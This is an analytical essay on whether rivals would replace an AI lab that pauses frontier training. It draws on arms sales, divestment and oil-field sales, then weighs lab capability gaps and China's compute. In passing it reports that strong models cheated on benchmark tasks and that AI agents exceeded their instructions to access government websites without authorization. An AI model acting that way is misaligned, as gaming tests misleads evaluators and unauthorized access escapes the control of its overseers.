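Economists can estimate how much withheld oil other producers replace without knowing who those producers are. But the replaceability argument also includes the claim that the successor is less careful, and testing that claim requires knowing who takes over. Sales of arms, shares and whole oil fields provide better evidence on this point, because outsiders can often identify the new seller or owner.

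### Arms for Saudi Arabia

In October 2016, while Saudi Arabia was fighting in Yemen with British weapons, Foreign Secretary Boris Johnson told the House of Commons that if Britain stopped supplying arms, other Western countries would rapidly take its place, with "nothing like the same compunctions, criteria or respect for humanitarian law". He said Britain would also lose its moderating influence on the war. The Conversation's *Britain shouldn't sell arms to the Saudis* quotes the speech and adds that the government routinely uses this argument. Opponents of a lone AI pause argue much the same thing, claiming that others will step in, that they will behave worse, and that staying involved brings influence.

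The Trump administration gave the same defence in 2019, when Congress voted to suspend arms transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In *'If we don't sell them arms, someone else will' is a myth*, Yousif, of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, accepts that countries can change suppliers but says that doing so costs money and has tactical and strategic disadvantages.

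These costs arise because an air force also needs spare parts, pilots and mechanics trained on its type of aircraft, and missiles that work with the aircraft's electronics. A country that changes supplier has to replace most of this, and may have to run two incompatible fleets for years while it does so. A rival supplier can therefore win the next order fairly easily, but the supplies and support that keep existing jets flying are the hardest part of the trade for it to replace. Campaign Against Arms Trade, a British pressure group, claims that Britain could ground half the Saudi air force within days by ending its supplies and support.

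Most customers of an AI lab depend less on their supplier than arms buyers do. A company that uses one lab's model over the internet can often switch to another's after some testing and rewriting, so rivals could probably take over a lab's sales faster than a foreign arms maker could take over a fleet. There seems to be no estimate, like the 57% for oil, of how much of a blocked arms sale other suppliers replace, so Johnson's "rapidly" remains an assertion.

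### The American restraint of 1977

In 1977, the United States tried to limit its arms sales before its rivals had agreed to limit theirs. President Jimmy Carter announced the policy in the *Statement of 19 May 1977 by the President of the United States* (United Nations, 1977). He said that world arms sales had risen to over $20 billion and that the United States made more than half of them.

The U.S. State Department's *Presidential Directive/NSC–13* contains Carter's orders on arms sales. The dollar value of new sales commitments had to fall in the next fiscal year, and the goal was to cut it further after that. The United States would not be the first to introduce a weapon into a region if it significantly raised combat capability there. It also would not sell newly developed advanced weapons until its own forces had them in service. American embassies could no longer promote arms sales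 without specific authorization.

Carter exempted the NATO countries, Japan, Australia and New Zealand from his limits on arms sales, promised to honour American responsibilities for Israel's security, and kept the right to make exceptions himself. He also conceded that unilateral restraint "can have only limited effectiveness without multilateral cooperation".

Carter sought cooperation on limiting arms sales from Western Europe and the Soviet Union, but only the Soviet Union entered serious talks. The Americans wanted limits on particular kinds of weapons and on sales to particular regions. In the U.S. State Department's *Presidential Directive/NSC–36*, written before the May 1978 talks in Helsinki, Carter told his delegation that its main task was to find out whether the Soviets were serious. According to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Transfers and Trade*, the two sides agreed on some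 principles and terminology but never on specific restrictions. The talks collapsed at their fourth round in December 1978, partly because Carter's officials were fighting over the policy.

While Carter's policy restrained American arms sales, the Soviet Union overtook the United States in deliveries of combat equipment, and other suppliers gained customers in developing countries, particularly in Latin America. Weapons often arrive years after a country orders them, so many of those deliveries probably came from contracts signed before the policy and don't show that other sellers replaced the United States.

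The United States hardly withdrew either. Carter approved F-5E fighters for Egypt and ninety F-15s and F-16s for Israel, and six months later gave preliminary approval to another $12 billion of advanced weapons for Iran. A committee that reviewed the policy partly blamed this lack of restraint for other suppliers' refusal to cooperate. The episode is therefore poor evidence that a real withdrawal would fail to persuade rivals to hold back. It is better evidence about a pause with many exceptions, in which the leader loses some customers and rivals have little reason to follow.

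### Why a sold share finds a buyer

When an investor sells shares in an oil company, the buyer pays the seller, and the company keeps its wells and its cash. The share price only has to fall far enough to attract a buyer with fewer scruples.

*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) explains two ways selling could still change the company. First, the new owners might use their votes to demand better conduct, though this is unlikely if the old owners sold because they cared more about conduct than other people do. Second, a lower share price raises the company's cost of capital, the return it has to offer investors, so some projects that were worth funding before no longer are.

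Berk and van Binsbergen calculate that the second effect is small. Socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of American stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies. The shares they avoid move so closely with the rest of the market that other investors will swap one for the other for a tiny gain. The cost of capital therefore rises by only 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points), or $44 a year on a $1 million project. Divestment would have a significant effect only if socially conscious investors held more than 80% of the market.

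When companies entered or left the FTSE USA 4 Good Index, which the largest social index fund follows, their share prices and cost of capital hardly changed.

The campaign against apartheid is an older test. By the end of the 1980s, about 150 educational institutions had sold shares in companies that did business in South Africa. In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (1999), Teoh, Welch and Wazzan examined how the markets reacted to the boycott. According to TIAS's *South Africa boycott was not as (financially) effective as perceived* (2008), they did this partly by estimating how each of ten important political events between March 1985 and October 1986 affected share values. They found little discernible effect on the companies, on banks with South African operations or on South African markets.

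In a passage quoted in NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*, Teoh, Welch and Wazzan suggest that the boycott of South Africa mainly moved shares and operations from "socially responsible" owners to "more indifferent investors and countries". If so, less careful successors took over. But they also explain that companies had so little business in South Africa that leaving cost them almost nothing, whereas a frontier lab that paused would be giving up its main business. Share prices also poorly measure the stigma that campaigners hoped to create, which might put pressure on a government without making any company less valuable.

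### When dearer capital makes a company dirtier

If divestment did raise the cost of capital, it might lead polluters to emit more. *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2024) used data from 2002 to 2020 to study how companies' emissions change after their finances improve or deteriorate. The dirtiest fifth of companies emitted 261 times as much greenhouse gas per dollar of revenue as the cleanest fifth.

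After a year in which a dirty company's shares returned 10%, its emissions fell by about 8 tonnes per million dollars of revenue. The average clean company emits only about 5 tonnes per million dollars. After a loss, the dirty companies' emissions rose, while clean companies' emissions barely changed in either case. Falling emissions might themselves have raised the share price, so Hartzmark and Shue repeated the test with the returns of other companies in the same industry and found the same pattern. It also appeared in three tests designed to isolate the cost of capital from other changes in a company's fortunes.

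Hartzmark and Shue explain the result by the timing of profits. A cleaner plant costs a lot now and pays off slowly, while an old plant brings in money at once. When capital is expensive, a company values early money more and keeps the old plant. But they measure emissions per dollar of revenue, and they accept that a large enough rise in the cost of capital would still shrink the company and its total emissions. They also don't claim that divestment has raised that cost much. If Berk and van Binsbergen's figure is right, divestment has too little effect to do much harm or good.

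If AI labs behave like these companies, money troubles would lead them to neglect safety work whose benefits come late. A careful lab's pause would improve its rivals' finances, because they would gain its customers. They could then better afford precautions, though they might spend the extra money on faster development instead.

### Leaving or staying to vote

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares selling shares (exit) with keeping them and voting (voice). In its model, a dirty company causes damage *h* and can become clean at a cost *d*. Cleaning up is worthwhile for society if *h* is greater than *d*. Some investors give other people's welfare a weight λ (lambda), from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (valuing it as much as their own).

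In a binding vote on cleaning up, a shareholder who owns a fraction *a* of the company loses *ad* if the company becomes clean, while everyone else gains *h* − (1 − *a*)*d*. The shareholder votes to clean up if λ[*h* − (1 − *a*)*d*] is greater than *ad*. When *a* is tiny, the personal loss almost vanishes and the condition becomes *h* > *d* for any λ above zero. If most shareholders care even slightly about others, the vote produces the best result for society.

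Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have spent $19 million to avoid pollution that cost society $350 million. Cleaning up would have cost the Bronfman family, which owned about a fifth of DuPont, $3.8 million. It would have cost an investor with a $500,000 portfolio spread across the whole market 19 cents. They calculate that the family would have preferred to pollute if it gave other people's welfare a weight below about 0.01, though they have no evidence that the family took part in the decision.

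Exit works through the share price. Suppose a fraction *m* of investors sell all their dirty shares. Selfish investors then buy more of them, so share values fall by only *md*, too little to make every company switch. The fraction of companies that become clean is:

*m* − *m*(1 − *m*)*k*

Here *k* is the cost of cleaning up divided by a dirty company's expected profit net of its setup cost. If *k* is one half, 5.5% of companies become clean when 10% of investors sell, and 37.5% become clean when half of investors sell. Selfish buyers undo part of the effect, much as other oil producers replace part of a withheld barrel, but each further seller has a larger effect than the one before.

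Selling also costs the investor money, because dirty shares become the better investment. If even the most responsible investor values the avoided damage (λ*h*) at less than three quarters of the clean-up cost, the model has only one stable outcome, in which nobody sells.

A careful lab faces a similar choice between leaving the frontier and staying to influence other developers. Broccardo and colleagues' result seems to favour staying, but staying works in their model because a majority vote binds the company, and a lab has no vote on what its rivals build. It can publish its methods and set an example, as Amodei hopes, but its rivals can ignore it.

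They also find that exit is more effective than voice if most investors are purely selfish. The replaceability argument assumes that rivals are less careful, so the lab's situation is closer to that case. If rivals care less about safety, it would be worse for one of them to lead, but a careful lab also has less reason to expect to persuade them. The argument therefore depends on rivals being careless enough to be dangerous as leaders but still willing to copy good practice. That is possible, for instance if customers or recruits reward the practice, but it requires separate evidence.

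The model leaves out one advantage of exit. An earlier summary, *Exit vs. Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2020), states that exit is better than voice at changing people's preferences and at pressing selfish people to behave responsibly. It adds that this pressure can succeed whether or not the cause is good.

### Oil fields under new owners

Oil field sales offer a direct test of whether a successor is worse, because the operator changes but the wells stay the same. One measure is flaring, the burning of gas that comes up with the oil. Satellites can detect it, so researchers don't have to rely on the operator's reports.

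In January 2021, Shell, TotalEnergies and Eni sold their stakes in a Nigerian oil licence that included the Umuechem field to Trans-Niger Oil & Gas, a private-equity-backed company with no climate targets. Satellites had detected no routine flaring there for four years before the sale, according to The Financial Express' *Oil giants sell dirty wells to buyers with looser climate goals*. Flaring increased immediately afterwards. The weekly maximum rose from 2 million to 10 million cubic feet, according to CleanTechnica's *Saving The Books, Cooking The Planet* (2022), and average flaring rose nearly ninefold, according to Quartz's *Oil companies are selling assets in a way that harms the climate*.

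The increase lasted. Climate Home News' *Gas flaring soars in Niger Delta* (2026) covers an analysis by the environmental watchdog SkyTruth, which found that the nearby Oyigbo field burned 15 times as much gas in 2024 as in 2020. Oyigbo is not a fully separate case, because Shell evidently sold it in the same deal as Umuechem. Shell sold Oyigbo for $533 million in early 2021, and Energy Voice gives the same sum for the licence that contains Umuechem. But Climate Home News also reports that other former Shell fields across the Niger Delta show the same pattern.

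A general rise in Nigerian flaring can't explain these figures. *Gas flaring hits five-year as net-zero pledge fizzles* (Ibrahim, 2025) reports that flaring has risen only 15.7% nationwide since the country's climate pledge in 2021. Higher output may explain part of the local increase, since Trans-Niger expected to triple production in the area, according to FIRSTonline. If so, the new owner caused more pollution both by pumping more oil and by handling the gas less carefully.

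After bp sold its Gulf of Suez fields in Egypt to Dragon Oil, flaring there rose to more than four times its earlier level, FIRSTonline reports. In Texas, the oil company Apache sold Slant Operating about 2,100 wells, including 859 inactive ones, which can leak methane until someone plugs them. Malek, Baxter and colleagues calculate in *Transferred Emissions*, a report for the Environmental Defense Fund, that Slant would need more than 120 years to plug its inactive wells at its usual pace, while Apache would need just over nine years for those it kept.

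Malek and colleagues warn that their case studies are not representative. They chose the cases from sales to private companies or to buyers with weaker climate commitments, so the cases show how bad a successor can be but not how bad the average one is. In their wider survey of 2,995 oil and gas deals from 2017 to 2021, the share in which a company with a climate commitment sold to one without it rose from about 10% in 2018 to 15% in 2021. But companies may not keep their commitments, and a buyer without one may still run a field well.

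Berg, Ma and Streitz (2023), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, studied the sellers more broadly. After the Paris climate agreement of 2015, large emitters became 9 percentage points more likely to dispose of polluting assets, by selling rather than closing them. Another version of the study estimates that such sales moved 369 million tonnes of emissions to companies that attract less attention. Berg and colleagues found no evidence that the sellers did more to reduce emissions in other ways.

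### How quickly and completely others take over, and who they are

How quickly a successor can take over depends on how much it has to build. Shares get a new owner the day they are sold, and an oil field can keep producing under a new operator because the wells already exist. Replacing a supplier's support for a fleet of fighter jets can take years. If an AI lab paused, rivals could serve its customers as soon as they had enough computing power, but they would have to do its unfinished research themselves. They could therefore replace its sales much faster than its contribution to new capabilities.

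When a company withdraws by selling an asset that keeps operating, the buyer replaces it fully and immediately. A lab that pauses and keeps its models to itself is more like an oil company that closes a field than one that sells it. The pause would be closer to a sale if the lab's researchers left for rivals and took their knowledge with them, so the lab hands over less if it keeps its staff together.

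How a successor takes over also affects how careful it is likely to be. Sellers of shares and oil fields are often trying to escape scrutiny or a bad conscience, so the buyers tend to be those who mind the harm less. If the leading AI lab paused, the next most capable developer would take the lead. That developer might be careless, but carelessness would not be the reason it took over, so the rise in flaring at Umuechem can't tell us how its safety record would compare with the paused lab's.

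## Whether rival American labs would fill a paused lab's place

If a leading American lab stopped training new models, its rivals could win its customers without matching its research, because many customers would accept a slightly weaker model. The rivals could also match its research, but months later than the careful lab would have done it. The claim that rivals would fill the lab's place is about which capabilities are developed and when, so it depends mainly on how far behind the rivals are.

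Suppose the closest rival is three months behind the careful lab and keeps working at an unchanged pace whatever the careful lab does. A six-week pause would delay the next dangerous capability by six weeks, because the careful lab would still reach it first. A year-long pause would delay it by only three months, because the rival would reach it first. The delay equals the length of the pause or the size of the lead, whichever is shorter, so a lab that is level with its rivals delays nothing by pausing.

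### How far apart the labs are

Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because, he says, American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He has an interest in making the delay look like a large sacrifice, but independent measurements broadly support him.

The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, its Capabilities Index. According to Globaia, the record on this index has passed from one lab to another 12 times since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. If that count runs to late 2026, the leading lab has changed about once every three or four months.

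Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes another index. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google* reports that the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored 50, 49 and 48 points around the start of 2026. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 nearly five points ahead of any other lab's best model. In November, it ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. A gap in points on this index doesn't convert neatly into months.

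The time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, are easier to convert into a lead in months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts early 2026 time horizons at about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 5.9 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 4.9 hours for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.5. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons doubled about every four months on METR's original plot. At that rate, Anthropic's twofold lead was worth about four months. But Opus 4.6 came out about two months after GPT-5.2, so the labs were probably closer than that. Metavert adds that later comparisons are harder because the strongest models began to exceed the range of the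 tasks or to cheat on them.

All these scores cover only models that outsiders can test. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. A lab's own researchers may be able to use such a model for months before anyone else sees it, so the true gap between labs may be larger or smaller than the gap between their public models.

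A lab can also keep its public lead while withholding a model. Within a week of Claude Fable 5's launch, Artificial Analysis listed it as unavailable. On the most heavily weighted test in the index, Anthropic's next-best model still scored 1638, compared with 1531 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

If the leader paused indefinitely, a rival would probably match its existing capabilities within a few months. The rival would probably be American, since Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. This part of the replacement premise is well supported. But the claim that rivals would arrive "at about the same time" is true only if a few months don't matter, and Anthropic evidently thought six weeks mattered enough to delay a training run.

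### What a pause frees and what it withholds

The example so far assumes that the rival's pace stays the same, but a pause might change it, and over a long pause even a small change matters more than the original lead. Suppose again that the rival starts three months behind. If the pause lets it work 20% faster, it makes up the three months after 15 months, and from then on the frontier is further along than if the careful lab had never stopped. If it works only 5% faster, making up the three months takes five years. If it works 20% slower, the frontier is nearly eight months behind schedule after two years. Whether a long pause delays anything therefore depends largely on what rivals gain and lose from it.

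A paused lab's rented chips would probably pass to others fastest. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September 2026 because it was short of computing power. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an estimate that demand for tokens, the units of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than supply. Others would take any chips a paused lab gave up as soon as its contracts allowed. Anthropic rents many of its chips from Google, which could use them for its own models if Anthropic gave them up.

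One lab's pause would move existing computing power around without increasing the supply of chips. Rivals that are turning customers away would use some of that power to serve those customers instead of training new models. A paused lab may also want to keep its chips, because safety work needs them too. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers.

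Staff would move more slowly, and the number who moved would depend on what work the lab gave them. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that during the delay Anthropic reassigned more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance frontier AI to projects such as alignment, the work of making AI behave as intended. Few of them are likely to change employers over six weeks. If a pause lasted a year, those who joined to build stronger models would have more reason to leave, and California generally doesn't enforce contracts that bar people from working for a competitor. Anyone who joined a rival would know which unpublished experiments had worked and which had failed, and that knowledge might help the rival more than the person's labor.

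A lab keeps the money it has already raised, even if its shareholders sell. Rivals benefit only when investors put new money into them that would otherwise have gone to the careful lab. This could happen at the next funding round, but falling behind technically doesn't always scare investors away. According to the Financial Times' *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* (2026), many investors are unconcerned about the risk that OpenAI falls behind in frontier models. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, told the newspaper that OpenAI's advantage now lies more in users' habits than in its research.

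If Xiao is right, ordinary users would leave a paused lab slowly. Businesses that pay for the strongest model would leave sooner, but the lab could keep selling its existing models until a rival's became clearly better. At the recent pace, that would take a few months.

A lab that pauses withholds new methods, along with new models whose outputs rivals could have used to train their own. Epoch AI finds that the best models with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This suggests that methods spread quickly. It doesn't show how much the developers of downloadable models learned from the leading labs, because those developers also do their own research.

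No one seems to have measured the net effect of these gains and losses. In the first few months, rivals would gain some chips and customers but few of the lab's staff, and they would still be catching up with models the lab had already released. Losing the paused lab's new methods would matter more later, once rivals had caught up and had no leader to copy.

### How a leader sets its rivals' pace

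A leading lab also speeds rivals up by competing with them. When it releases a model with a new ability, its rivals' investors see a reason to spend more, and their managers have a score to beat. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, write in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that "competition drives progress". If they are right, removing a competitor should slow progress at least a little. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) leads others to race too. It adds that a lab can set an example on safety from second place, as Amodei accepts.

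OpenAI's reaction to Google's success in December 2025 shows how strong this pressure can be. According to TBPN Digest (2025), Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff and concentrated the company's efforts on ChatGPT, instead of spreading them across research, social networks, commerce and hardware. But this meant turning towards its main product and away from some research, so competition doesn't always speed up the work that makes models more capable.

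Frequent releases can be misleading in the same way. In November 2026, the same week it reported on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, Artificial Analysis noted that Google was still speeding up its releases. Google's new model, Gemini 4 Neon, cost about 17% less per task than its predecessor but was only slightly more capable.

A pause by one lab would also leave the others competing with each other. At the start of 2026, three labs were within two points of one another. If Anthropic had paused then, OpenAI and Google would still have been one or two points apart, with nearly as much reason to hurry as before. The pressure would ease noticeably only if the paused lab had been far ahead of the rest. A better reason to expect rivals to slow down is that they would no longer have the paused lab's example to follow, and they can't learn from each other what none of them has discovered.

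The slowdowns of 2026 are a limited test of whether rivals would fill a paused lab's place. In August OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI wrote that stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Beaumont reports that in September the company paused all training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization.

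Rivals neither stopped nor obviously rushed to take advantage. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases but that neither was stopping. Anthropic said it had built a monitoring tool similar to OpenAI's, according to Fortune (2026). In September Altman told his staff he was considering a joint pause with rival labs. The Conversation's *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown soon afterwards, Altman and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, agreed. Anthropic then delayed its own training run. Judging by its releases, Google was not visibly slowing down.

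Several labs had reasons to slow down apart from OpenAI's pause, because security incidents had alarmed people across the industry. Amodei described Anthropic's delay as a proactive decision.

The aftermath is better evidence of how a short pause affects a lab's competitive position. OpenAI had the second-ranked public model by mid-November, so several weeks of disruption had not pushed it out of the leading group. Amodei likewise claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, yet its new model still topped the Artificial Analysis index in June. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both companies acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. That disadvantage was evidently bearable over weeks, but nobody has tried pausing for a year.

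### Two withdrawals from military work

People who think rivals would quickly replace a careful lab can point to two cases in which an American company refused military work and other companies took it over.

The more recent case began when the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Altman announced the same evening that OpenAI had agreed to supply its models for the military's classified networks. xAI had accepted the Pentagon's condition a few days earlier.

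OpenAI, which replaced Anthropic, also accepted the wording about lawful purposes that Anthropic had rejected. But it claimed to share much of Anthropic's position, saying its agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. After critics called these protections weak, OpenAI tightened the surveillance wording within days.

OpenAI signed with the Pentagon within hours, but the Pentagon gave itself up to six months to stop using Claude. Even when a replacement is ready, a customer needs time to rebuild the systems that depend on the old model. OpenAI could sign so quickly only because it had already trained the models it was selling.

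The older case is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. After thousands of Google employees protested against the company's involvement, Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew its contract, which ran into 2019. Maven continued, with the software company Palantir taking over a central role and Amazon and Microsoft also winning work. Google later returned to military AI.

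Google had described its contribution as open-source software for recognizing objects. Other companies could use the same software or write their own, so the Pentagon did not have to wait for one of them to reproduce a discovery unique to Google.

In both cases a customer knew what it wanted, had the money and could choose among companies that already had suitable technology. When nobody has yet achieved a capability, rivals have no finished substitute to offer, and how long a pause delays it depends on how far behind they are. After Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer in February, OpenAI replaced its contract but not its research, and in June Anthropic released the highest-scoring model on the Artificial Analysis index.

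The two cases are therefore good evidence that rivals would take a paused lab's customers, at least those determined to buy, but they give little indication of how soon rivals would build the model the lab had decided not to build.

### When AI does the research

AI models now do part of the research that produces their successors, so even a short pause might set a lab back a long way. METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes METR's wider conclusion that capabilities are advancing at about twice the earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration but has no decisive evidence.

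Faster research doesn't by itself make a lead more durable. If every lab doubled its pace at once, a rival three months behind would catch up with a paused leader in six weeks. An open-ended pause would then delay the frontier by only six weeks, although each week would hold back twice as much progress as before. A lead compounds only if the leader speeds up more than its rivals do, for example because its researchers use a strong unreleased model.

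Suppose the lab with the better model does research 25% faster than its rival, and the careful lab starts three months ahead. If the careful lab keeps working, its lead grows to six months within a year. If it pauses for three months, the rival catches up. If it pauses for four, it restarts one month behind, and the gap grows to four months over the next year. In this invented example, a lab can pause for as long as its lead lasts and still return as an equal, but if it pauses slightly longer, it keeps falling further behind after it resumes work.

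This gives a careful lab a reason to keep its pauses short, or to set a date for reviewing them. It also makes uncertainty about the size of the lead more harmful. A lab that believed it was four months ahead when it was only two would plan a pause that was far too long.

Leads may not yet compound this strongly. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and that the staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models have improved most at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and developers find it harder to train them to choose a new research direction. If people still have to make those choices, a better model speeds up only part of a lab's work.

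In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts of the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time with data from inside the labs. Extrapolations from benchmarks give lengths 33 times OpenAI's own figure for real work and 41 times Google's. Real research is messier than a benchmark, and according to Naam the difference has been growing. A lab's advantage in test scores may therefore give its researchers a much smaller advantage in practice.

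The record-holder at the frontier has also changed 12 times in under four years, which suggests that leads have been easy to lose. But AI did little of the research for most of that time, so the pattern may not last.

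## Whether Chinese developers would take the lead

If a single American lab paused, other American labs would still be ahead of China. Suppose the careful lab leads its closest American rival by three months and the best Chinese developer by seven. An open-ended pause would eventually cut the American lead over China from seven months to four, but the leader would still be American. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts Kimi, one of the strongest Chinese models, 11 or 12 points behind the top closed models on the Artificial Analysis index, so withdrawing any one of them would still leave Kimi behind the rest.

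A Chinese developer would be next in line for the lead only if all American developers paused. How long the United States could wait would then depend on how far behind that developer was and how fast it could advance without an American leader to follow.

### How many months behind Chinese models are

Every model that has led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index since 2023 is American. Chinese models have lagged by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. More recent estimates are at the short end. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post, relays reporting by The Information that researchers at the Chinese lab DeepSeek put the gap at three to six months in internal discussions in October 2026.

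Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far models with downloadable weights trail closed ones at hacking. In July it estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten during most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a test on three new simulated networks in which the Chinese model, released in October, did about as well as an Anthropic model from June, about four months earlier.

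Test scores can make the same lag look very large or very small. In July, AISI and its American counterpart tested the cyber capabilities of the earlier Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one test, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. But Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found the performance gap between the two countries' best models had largely closed. Neither finding shows how many months ahead American models are, because that depends on when they reached the scores Chinese models have now.

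The estimated lag also depends on the method. Suppose a Chinese model released in July falls between American models from January and April in capability. Comparing it with the April model gives a lag of three months, which is too short because the Chinese model is weaker, while comparing it with the January model gives six months, which is too long. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth curve to each country's models and measure the distance between the curves. Most of these estimates are consistent with a lead of three to seven months for released models.

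### The gap in computing power

China is much further behind in computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of the country's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much power it could supply to computers, and estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips it probably contained. They concluded that Horinger has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

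Measured in time, Horinger is a little over two years behind, since the world's largest site had the computing power of 80,000 H100s in August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The record has doubled every seven months since then. Horinger should reach 141,000 by early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The record had passed that level by February 2025, so the lag would then be about three years.

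China has a greater shortage of chips than of data centres to put them in. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, a much smaller difference than the one between Horinger and Colossus 2. But Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and each is less powerful. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

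Chinese labs could stay within months of the frontier partly because they did not rely only on Chinese chips. Parekh lists three American resources they used: Nvidia chips smuggled into China, Nvidia chips rented in data centres abroad, and answers from American models. Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power from outside China and used it to train Kimi K3.

### What chips would do to the lead during a pause

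An American pause would not by itself give Chinese labs more chips. How fast the American lead shrank would depend on whether export controls held during the pause.

The United States tightened those controls on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Exporters also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the recipient is American-owned. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), wants to stop Chinese companies from getting around its chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

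Existing data centres have 90 days to obtain a licence, so the rule won't take full effect until about mid-February 2027. Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, Parekh reports. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its data-centre plans abroad (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*).

If the controls held, Chinese labs would have to catch up mainly with the chips they already had, Huawei's new ones and whatever they could smuggle. Smuggling helps a single lab more than it helps the whole country. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. (This fast memory, which sits beside the processor, is the part Huawei finds hardest to obtain.)

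A pause of several years would give Chinese manufacturers time to improve. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to supply 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold, which would cancel much of Huawei's gain. Experts interviewed for Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expect the new controls to limit China's access to chips in the short term but give Beijing another reason to develop its own.

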